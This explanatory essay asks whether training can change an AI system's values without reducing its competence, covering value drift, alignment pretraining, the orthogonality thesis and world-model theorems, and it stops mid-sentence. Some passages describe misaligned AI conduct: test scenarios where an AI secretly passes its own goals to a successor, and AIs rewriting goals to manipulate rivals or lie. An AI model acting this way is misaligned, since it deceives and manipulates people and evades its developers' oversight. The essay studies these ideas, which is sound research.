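# How far an AI system's values can be altered without impairing its general competence

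## What it means to change a system's values and keep its competence

An AI system's values are its stable dispositions to favour some outcomes and actions over others, as shown in its choices and answers. Calling them values does not imply that the system has feelings. Its general competence is its knowledge and its ability to reason, plan and follow instructions across many kinds of task, whatever goal the tasks serve. Developers often change a system's values deliberately, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, sound warmer or keep out of political arguments. They want it to stay as good at chemistry and arithmetic as it was before, but sometimes it gets worse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax when it comes from training a model to behave as its developers intend.

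It matters how far a system's values can change before its competence suffers, because people hope to correct badly behaved systems without crippling them. It matters equally to those who fear that someone could train a capable system toward harm without making it less capable. A change of values might also reduce competence indirectly, because competence may depend on at least a minimal ability to model other agents, which the change could damage.

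### Where a language model gets its values

Most of the measurements concern large language models. These are neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections (the weights). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text for weeks or months, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the network predicts the text badly. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it receives.

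The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the already trained model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. The rewards may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Steering instead alters the network's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights.

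A model can acquire values at any stage of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models through fine-tuning by asking them 550 value-laden questions at intervals, on topics such as immigration and abortion. A second model classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers most, and most of that change came early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

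The next stage in their experiments was preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With a standard dataset this changed values less, although one algorithm still produced a shift of 0.27 toward support on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues traced the small effect to the data. The two responses in a pair usually express much the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When they built pairs that did differ in values, training changed the model's values, and different algorithms produced different values from the same data.

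Pretraining can shape a model's values before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option, such as one where an AI system designing its successor can pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The ordinary base model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. A model pretrained on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well picked it 9% of the time.

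### Predicting a mind, attributing one, and caring about it

Pretraining on human writing also has to teach a model something about people, because people wrote the text and appear throughout it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a base model continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

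Such a representation, called an agent model, predicts something's behaviour by treating it as having its own goals and information. Theory of mind is the broader ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, including false beliefs such as Linda's belief that David is a disinterested friend. One well-written story is weak evidence of this ability, because betrayal at the office is a familiar plot that a model might reproduce with little inference.

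A persona is a character that a language model can express, and the helpful assistant that users meet is the default one. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them. They use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. If they are right, there is some reason to expect that a model's values can be changed with little loss of competence, because training could switch the persona while leaving the model's knowledge in place. But they are unsure how complete their account is, and it doesn't estimate how much competence would be lost.

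Predicting another agent, saying that it has a mind, and caring what happens to it are three different things. A chess player may predict a chess program by treating it as wanting to win, yet deny that it has a mind. Someone can believe that an octopus has a mind without being able to predict what it will do next. A confidence trickster predicts his victims well and grants that they have minds, but doesn't care what happens to them. Skill at prediction is part of a system's competence, while caring is part of its values. Mind-attribution, the tendency to say that something has a mind, concerns what a system asserts, and training can target it directly, for instance by teaching a model to deny that it has experiences.

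A person's values can change without impairing their competence. Whether the same is true of a given network is an empirical question, since the same weights may support both. If training a model to stop caring about others also made it worse at predicting them, that would limit how far its values could change without impairing its competence.

### Possible in principle, reachable by training

Whether a system's values can change without harm to its competence involves two questions. The first is whether a competent system with the new values could exist at all. Philosophers discuss this as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The second is whether training can give an existing system those values without impairing its competence. Even if a competent system with the new values could exist, the available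 training methods may be unable to produce it from the current one.

Tice and colleagues gave all their pretrained models identical fine-tuning, then tested them with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI systems picked the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It averaged 0.45 on seven capability tests, against the ordinary model's 0.49. A model of that size can therefore have those dispositions with only a modest loss of competence, but the fine-tuning did not give the ordinary model the same dispositions.

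That result shows that one method failed, but a claim that some set of values is out of reach has to cover other methods too. The fine-tuning also did not directly target the behavior being tested, since its safety examples dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests, while the test scenarios dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. Another method mostly succeeded. Tice and colleagues took the finished ordinary base model, trained it on a further billion tokens (word fragments), half of them from the synthetic documents, and then fine-tuned it as before. Its misalignment rate was 15.2%, against 13.2% in the same comparison for the model that had seen such documents throughout its training.

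### How to measure a limit

To ask how far values can go, one needs a score for the change in values, a score for competence, and a decision about how much competence one is willing to lose. Call the original model $M_0$. Let $d(M_0, M)$ be the distance between its values and those of a retrained model $M$, let $c$ be the competence score, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated loss. The limit is then

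$$L(\varepsilon) = \max \{\, d(M_0, M) : M \in R(M_0),\; c(M_0) - c(M) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $R(M_0)$ is the set of all models that any training method could produce from $M_0$. If $M$ may instead be any system whatever, the same expression asks the question of possibility in principle.

To be useful, the definition needs to cap the data and computing power that training may use. Otherwise, "any training method" would include erasing the weights and starting again, and the original model would no longer constrain the result.

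Suppose a model picks the option its trainers want in 20% of test dilemmas and scores 70 on a broad set of competence tests. The trainers try three training runs and will accept a loss of 2 points in competence. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Run (invented figures) | Value score | Change in values | Competence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | – | 70 | – |
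| A: short, gentle training | 45 | 25 | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| B: longer, with old material mixed in | 70 | 50 | 68.5 | 1.5 |
| C: long and aggressive | 90 | 70 | 64 | 6 |

Runs A and B stay within the tolerance and run C does not. Run B shows that the limit is at least 50 points. Run C shows only that one aggressive method exceeds the tolerated loss, so the limit could still be above 70. A fourth method might reach 90 or more with a loss of only 1 point. In real experiments too, a success gives a lower bound on the limit, while a failure bounds only the method that failed. Bhatia and colleagues report that their supervised fine-tuning did not lower scores on four standard tests, which gives a lower bound for fairly mild changes of opinion.

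The scores also depend on choices about how to define and measure values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences and places each model at a point on ten dimensions, such as power, tradition and benevolence, so that a change in values can be measured as a geometric distance. But changes of equal distance may not be equally hard to make. In one Qwen model, changing the prompt alone raised the power score from 0.44 to 0.85, while shallow interventions hardly changed the tradition score. If a sentence in the prompt can shift a score that far, a single measurement is weak evidence of a stable disposition, and testers need to question the model in many different contexts.

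The measured limit also depends on which competence one wants to keep. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on a Llama model with an adjustable weight between safety and usefulness in a task. A fairly wide range of settings improved programming with little loss of safety, but only a narrow range did the same for mathematics.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) formally analyses the reverse problem, in which the aim is to improve performance on a new task while limiting the loss of alignment. Its theorems place upper bounds on the shortfalls in both capability and alignment. A stronger penalty on lost alignment raises the bound on the capability shortfall, though an actual model's shortfall may be much smaller than the bound.

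### Why harmless training has to be the comparison

Run C's loss of 6 points may have come from its new values. But any long and aggressive training might have done the same through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. To find out, the trainers need a benign control, which is a copy of the original model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the control scores 65. If the two effects simply add, the training itself caused about 5 points of the loss and the values about 1. Run C still fails the test, but the trainers should look for a gentler method rather than conclude that the values are incompatible with competence. If the control had stayed at 70, they would have reason to suspect the values, or at least the examples used to teach them.

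The value score needs the same check, because harmless training changes it too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, gave the resulting models 1,840 unsafe requests, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. One Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful responses 27% of the time before fine-tuning. That rate was 8.5% after training on school mathematics problems and 48.7% after training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, though neither dataset had anything to do with safety. An experimenter who had added some moral instruction to the mathematics data and run no control could have credited the instruction with a large improvement that came from the mathematics.

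The rise to 48.7% came at least partly from a loss of competence that was recorded as a fault in the models' values. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that models trained to answer with a single letter or word had begun to answer everything that way, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, so anyone who checked competence on that test alone would have seen only improvement.

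The choice of safety test can determine whether training appears to make a model safer or less safe. After training on the mathematics problems, a Llama model gave harmful responses much less often than before to one set of unsafe requests, but more often to another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by a definite capability goal and always checking whether the model's responses are still coherent text. These steps are sensible but not quite enough to show whether general competence is intact, since accuracy on the task a model has just practised is little evidence of the abilities it did not practise. The researchers also call their measure of capability limited.

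A competence score has to draw on several kinds of test. Two common ones are MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. MMLU alone would be a poor guide. Leading models already score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which leaves little room to tell them apart, and the same models can fail at much simpler tasks. Which model appears to have lost the most competence can also depend on the test. In Tice and colleagues' results, the model that saw the synthetic documents throughout pretraining scored higher on MMLU than the one that saw them only near the end (0.51 to 0.47), but lower on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions (0.74 to 0.83).

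## The argument that any values can go with any level of competence

Failed training runs show only the limits of the methods tried, so another approach is to ask which combinations of goals and abilities a mind could have in principle. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly all combinations are possible.

### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom claims only that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which leaves room for exceptions. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to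 count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include judging whether the ends are worth pursuing. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around it.

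Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that the usual argument for existential risk from AI conflates two notions of intelligence. One premise concerns general intelligence, while the other, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only instrumental intelligence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. General competence is also instrumental, so the thesis applies to it directly. It applies less directly to values, because it concerns final goals, which are only one kind of value. A stable habit of refusing certain requests is also a value, and it need not serve any goal.

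Bostrom allows some exceptions. Complicated goals take up memory, so a very unintelligent system may be unable to have them. A goal also has to connect with the agent's decision-making, and making that connection may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This claim is easier to defend but less informative, because it would be true even if high intelligence ruled out half of all goals.

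### From ideal agents to machines that people could build

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends it at length. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false "taken literally", and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with nearly any of the remaining goals.

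He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives a numerical reward and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, after weighing every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. The reward can be based on any measurable goal without changing the rest of AIXI. The thesis therefore seems true of ideal agents, although no computer could run AIXI.

To extend the argument to machines that could exist, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like designer with some goal $G$ that works out the most effective physically possible agent for pursuing $G$. The designer itself is impossible, but the agent it designs could exist because it is an ordinary physical machine. This step leaves a gap, because it establishes only that every goal has a best possible agent. The best agent for $G$ might still be much less capable than the best agent for some other goal.

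Armstrong argues that any values can go with any level of competence by listing what a doubter would have to accept. If no efficient agent with goal $G$ could exist, then a human society that badly wanted to design one would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. So would a well-resourced society that set out to achieve $G$, since a society can count as an agent. Armstrong thinks the second consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature. He has a point, because people have organised themselves efficiently around many different aims.

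But people often pursue a strange aim for pay or out of fear, in which case it is not their final goal. Armstrong answers by imagining a machine in which one component coerces the rest. That component measures progress toward $G$ and punishes the rest of the system, whose only goal is to survive, when progress slows. It need not be intelligent. Whether $G$ is the final goal of the whole machine is partly a matter of definition, but the machine would reliably choose whatever promoted $G$, and that is enough for $G$ to count among its values.

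One of his arguments about machines more intelligent than people uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If an Oracle could exist, a human-level system with goal $G$ could ask it what each action would lead to, and then choose the best action for $G$. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with goal $G$. So anyone who believes that superintelligence is possible only with certain goals has to deny that an Oracle is possible. That is awkward, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

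Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. He thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals, but allows that agents with some kinds of goals may be possible in theory but unreachable in practice.

### Whether an unusual goal makes an agent less capable

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stronger version of the thesis, which addresses the gap in Armstrong's second step. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates the two versions. The weak form is that for every tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be inefficient or contorted, because the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself.

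The argument for the strong form imagines rich aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number, and they would not forget to eat in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem, which one can write as

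$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w \mid \pi)\, U(w)$$

where $\pi$ is a plan, $w$ is an outcome, $P(w \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the plan leads to that outcome, and $U(w)$ is the outcome's score. All the agent's knowledge of the world goes into $P$, and its goal appears only in $U$. If staples replace paperclips in $U$, everything the agent knows about wire, factories and human customers is as accurate as before.

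People could not make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid. The strong form excludes impossible goals like this one, because the difficulty is in the goal itself. But the strong form would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are. An agent paid to make paperclips would not need that blind spot, so it could be more intelligent.

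In the comments under the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that people were too confident in the thesis. Yudkowsky proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the shortfall disappears as agents become more sophisticated. Even if the standard were only 50% efficiency, he thought 99% confidence was far too high, though he would call the thesis "very likely". He also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. One possible reason is that trainers may be able to supervise only goals that depend directly on what a system senses. Much of the disagreement is about how large a loss of competence one may ignore.

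### Values that competence may require

The exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong make for self-referring goals have practical relevance. An agent that wanted to be less efficient could start with any level of intelligence but would then lose it. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. A developer who taught a model to value knowing nothing about nerve agents would be giving it a milder goal of the same kind. Bostrom also notes that an agent may prefer less knowledge if its final goals include ignorance of certain facts. In such a case, losing competence is part of what the agent values, so a better training method could not prevent the loss.

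Armstrong's examples of excessively complex goals include one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Nothing that developers want to teach a language model is nearly that complex, but complexity can be an obstacle for simple systems. A system that cannot represent other agents' interests cannot have the goal of serving them. A commenter on the online essay *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks this kind of case refutes the thesis, because some goals don't fit into an overly simple world-model, but Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for such cases.

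A more serious worry is that competence may require certain values. An agent that didn't care whether its beliefs were accurate, never explored and abandoned every task halfway would achieve very little, whatever it wanted. If concern for accuracy, willingness to explore and persistence have to be final values, then no competent agent can lack them.

The standard reply is that an agent can hold them as means. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it:

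$$V = \mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Here $a$ is an action and $o$ is what the agent would learn. Imagine a paperclip maximiser with enough wire for one production run and two machines, one of which is broken. The working machine would make 100 paperclips. The agent can expect 50 paperclips if it picks a machine at random and 100 if it inspects them first, so it should inspect them unless doing so would lose it more than 50 paperclips. The agent doesn't need to value truth for its own sake to do this, and the same reasoning gives it a reason to run experiments and finish them. Arbital gives the same answer to the objection that a paperclip maximiser would lack the curiosity to study electromagnetism: if the critic can see that the study would eventually lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent maximiser can see it too.

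In this idealised model $V$ is never negative, whatever the goal, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Bostrom points out that $V$ can still be zero, and that learning takes time and resources. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Some goals may therefore be compatible with broad competence but give an agent no reason to keep it.

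The reply also works best for an agent that is already competent. A beginner cannot calculate how useful an investigation will be, because it does not yet know what there is to find. It may need curiosity and care about accuracy as standing habits, which help it before it can work out why they do. This doesn't refute the thesis, since the same habits would serve a paperclip maximiser and a doctor equally well. But the habits are stable dispositions, and so values in the broad sense, and further training could weaken them along with the values it was meant to change.

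*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but a language model learns chemistry by predicting text, and its survival does not depend on chemistry. The text reflects the needs of the people who wrote it, so the model's knowledge may be organised around human concerns, but it doesn't follow that the model must share them. A theorem about world models and an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton are both relevant to the further question of what a competent agent has to represent.

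### Agents that do not divide into beliefs and values

The formula for choosing a plan separates the agent's knowledge, $P$, from its goal, $U$. In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that real agents do not divide this way. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all goals converge as intelligence increases. According to her obliqueness thesis, agents have components that are neither purely beliefs nor purely values, and these change as an agent becomes more intelligent but do not all converge.

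One of her main arguments starts from the limits on how much an agent can compute. To follow the formula exactly, an agent would have to assign consistent probabilities to every outcome of every plan, which no agent in a complex environment can do. The beliefs and preferences of simple agents fit the formula badly. More intelligent agents tend to fit it better, partly because inconsistency leads to losses. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink they started with. So high intelligence is hard to combine with very incoherent values, and low intelligence with perfectly coherent ones.

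A defender of the thesis can answer that coherence restricts the form of an agent's values but not their content. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser can both be perfectly coherent, and Taylor agrees that such agents seem possible. But she thinks the content shifts too, because agents express their values in terms of what they believe exists, and learning changes those beliefs. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then works out that there is no heaven. It has to drop the goal or reinterpret it, and the old goal doesn't determine which reinterpretation is right.

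Taylor also uses some simple algebra to argue that an agent's choices may not reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state of the world by the score of what happens in it. Suppose one doubles the weight that an agent gives to every state in which it rains, and halves the score of everything that happens in the rain:

$$2P(w) \times \tfrac{1}{2}U(w) = P(w)\,U(w)$$

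The products of probability and value are unchanged. Rescaling the probability weights so that they add up to 1 changes every plan's total by the same factor, so the agent ranks its plans as before. For example, someone who thinks rain is likely but minds it little may carry an umbrella on exactly the same days as someone who thinks it less likely and minds it more. This makes it hard to infer a model's values from its choices, since retraining may have changed the model's predictions rather than its values.

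Armstrong's two-part machine would be built to keep its goal separate from its predictions, so this kind of entanglement is not inevitable. But ordinary language models have no such built-in separation, and Taylor's account probably describes them better than the strong form does.

### Whether intelligence pulls goals in one direction

Taylor expects goals to drift without converging, but in 2026 a writer known as lumpenspace predicted that they would converge. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but doubts that such a goal would last among agents that improve themselves and compete. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to resist changes that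 would make its motives more adaptable, while its rivals pursued greater capability directly. Lumpenspace therefore expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence itself.

Lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence as a means, but thinks the goal would remain a handicap, without estimating how large. For a mind that could run a galaxy, keeping track of what counts as a paperclip might take trivial effort. Selection also does not always favour intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed to ants, which flourish because they suit their surroundings, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly mutating agents might outcompete very clever ones. An agent might also defeat all its rivals before selection had time to act. Lumpenspace calls this "the real crux" and answers that holding on to power would still take a great deal of intelligence. That is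 probably true, but the agent would only need to value intelligence as a means. In any case, the thesis is about which agents someone could design, so a prediction about which agents will win a competition does not contradict it.

Some moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, expect greater intelligence to lead to better values. They argue that a mind capable of discovering mathematics would also discover what is worth pursuing, and would then pursue it. Armstrong mentions a version of this argument, going back to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, in which every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others.

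Bostrom replies to the moral realist that even if there are moral facts, and even if nobody could fully understand them without acting on them, an agent might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still plan extremely well. The realist can ask why a mind that reasons well about everything else should fail at this one subject. A plausible answer is that mistakes about arithmetic spoil an agent's plans, whereas a paperclip maximiser that is indifferent to a moral truth may make just as many paperclips. Arbital notes that it could even predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong. To refute the thesis, the realist would have to show that an agent unmoved by morality must also be worse at something else.

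### Goals that an agent has reason to rewrite

An intelligent agent normally has reason to protect its final goals. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that they would if he took it. Miller and colleagues describe an exception, in which an AI may advance its present goals by changing them, if others can see the change and treat the AI better because of it.

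In one of their examples, an AI promises Alice a reward for cooperating, but once she has cooperated, paying her would no longer serve its goals. She foresees this, so she doesn't cooperate. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that it hates to break promises, she can trust it. In another example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below $80 unbearable will probably get its $80, unless the other agent is just like it, in which case both get nothing. An agent could also benefit from becoming more willing to lie. If the defender of a castle cannot lie, he will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker will take his silence as proof of weakness. Since a more intelligent AI would understand such situations better, Miller and colleagues conclude that its goals would come to depend on its intelligence.

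How much an AI would change its goals depends on its rivals. An AI with no powerful rivals has no reason to change them, and one with a few may change them somewhat. If many equally powerful AIs were barely surviving, each could gain a slight advantage by giving a larger fraction $p$ of its goals' total weight to influencing the others. Any AI that didn't do this would die, so $p$ would approach 1 and the survivors might end up with nearly identical goals.

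Miller and colleagues accept that these cases count only against a strong thesis, that nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence in any environment. (Yudkowsky's strong form is different and concerns efficiency.) The cases don't count against their weak thesis, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Bostrom had already listed social signalling among the reasons an agent might have for changing its own goals. The original goal also keeps some influence, since a paperclip maximiser would accept a change only if it expected the change to produce more paperclips. Miller and colleagues think it would probably insert a provision against later changes that reduced the number of paperclips. The AI also needs some skill at predicting other agents, because it gains from a new goal only if they respond as it expected.

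### From possible minds to a particular network

Bostrom says his thesis does not mean that it is easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. Armstrong likewise addresses only which agents can exist, not whether an agent's goals can change while its intelligence stays the same. Some designs restrict which goals an agent can have. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework the design so that its goal was for large diamonds to exist in the outside world.

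*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a habit of arguing that any values can in theory go with any level of intelligence, then assuming that the two will be almost unrelated in practice. The criticism is fair, because training can relate them. Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model* starts from the principle that training favours motivations that lead to behaviour that gets them selected. Quite different motivations can lead to equally successful behaviour, so training does not determine a system's values, but it makes some combinations of values and abilities much more likely than others.

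The orthogonality thesis implies that some system could be highly competent without caring what people want. It leaves open whether retraining a particular network to stop caring would make it worse at predicting people.

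## Whether general competence requires a model of other agents

Losing skill at predicting people would reduce a system's general competence only to the extent that its other abilities rely on that skill. Negotiation clearly relies on it, but algebra may not. Models of other agents also vary in complexity, and some tasks may need only a simple one.

### Grades of agent modelling

A delivery robot that shares a hospital's corridors with a porter only has to predict her movements over the next second or two to avoid bumping into her, and her current speed and direction are usually enough for that. It could predict the path of an empty wheelchair rolling down a slope in the same way.

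The robot needs to treat her as having a goal when it has never seen her in her present situation. If the door she normally uses to reach the pharmacy is locked, her past movements are a poor guide to what she will do, but a robot that represents her goal can expect her to look for another way round. Helping people also requires representing their goals, since nobody can finish a job for someone without some idea of what they were trying to do.

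What she does may also depend on what she knows. When the lift is out of order, she will take the stairs if she has seen the notice. A robot that doesn't track what she knows can't work out which facts are worth telling her. And if she firmly believes that the lift is working, the robot has to represent a false belief, which means keeping her beliefs about the building separate from its own. It needs to do this to correct someone's mistake on purpose or to exploit it.

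She also has beliefs about the robot. She will walk on if she expects it to give way, and stop if she thinks it hasn't noticed her. Bargaining, bluffing and winning someone's trust all depend on representing what others think of oneself. Miller and colleagues imagined an AI that rewrites its goals so that Alice will trust its promises. Such an AI has to work out that Alice would otherwise distrust it.

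Children learn to model other agents in stages. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) reports evidence that infants can recognise others' goals by nine months, and that children understand differences in motivation before differences in belief, and false beliefs later still. So a young child, at least, can track goals without being able to track false beliefs.

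A habit can replace any of these abilities in familiar situations. A robot that has met the porter at the broken lift a hundred times can learn what she does there without representing her beliefs. An argument that a competent system needs a model of other agents therefore has to rest on the range of situations the system can handle.

### What a general agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also shows how to extract this model just by observing which action the agent chooses for each goal.

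In their framework, an environment consists of states, actions and a transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can reach any state from any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent observes the whole state.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of that depth or less,

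$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible rules for choosing actions and $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices must not be random, but the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone built or trained it.

To see how the extraction works, suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and winning one of two bets: that the door will open at most $r$ times, or that it will open more than $r$ times. The robot chooses the bet, and its first action reveals the choice because the two bets begin with different actions. With $r = 6$, an optimal robot bets on more than 6, which has a probability of 0.65. With $r = 7$, it bets on at most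 7, which has a probability of 0.62. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot would widen it, because it might switch slightly too early or too late.

The theorem limits the error in the extracted probability $\hat{P}$. For any $n$ above 1,

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

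When the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its bound is 0.22 at depth 101 and approaches zero as the goals get deeper. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it keeps some ability at very long tasks. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so a capable agent may know little about such events.

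Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer useful limits on these probabilities from the agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents they trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals. The theorem establishes only that an agent's choices contain enough information to simulate the environment, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

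### Random choices and hidden conditions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that an agent only partly observes. Both extensions bring the theorem closer to real systems, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and no system directly observes what another agent wants or believes.

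For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" would win half its bets without knowing how often the door opens. Since even the best possible agent can't win more than all of them, the coin-tosser's failure rate on such goals would never exceed one half. When $\delta$ is below one half, Cifuentes's bound for goals of depth $2n+1$ is

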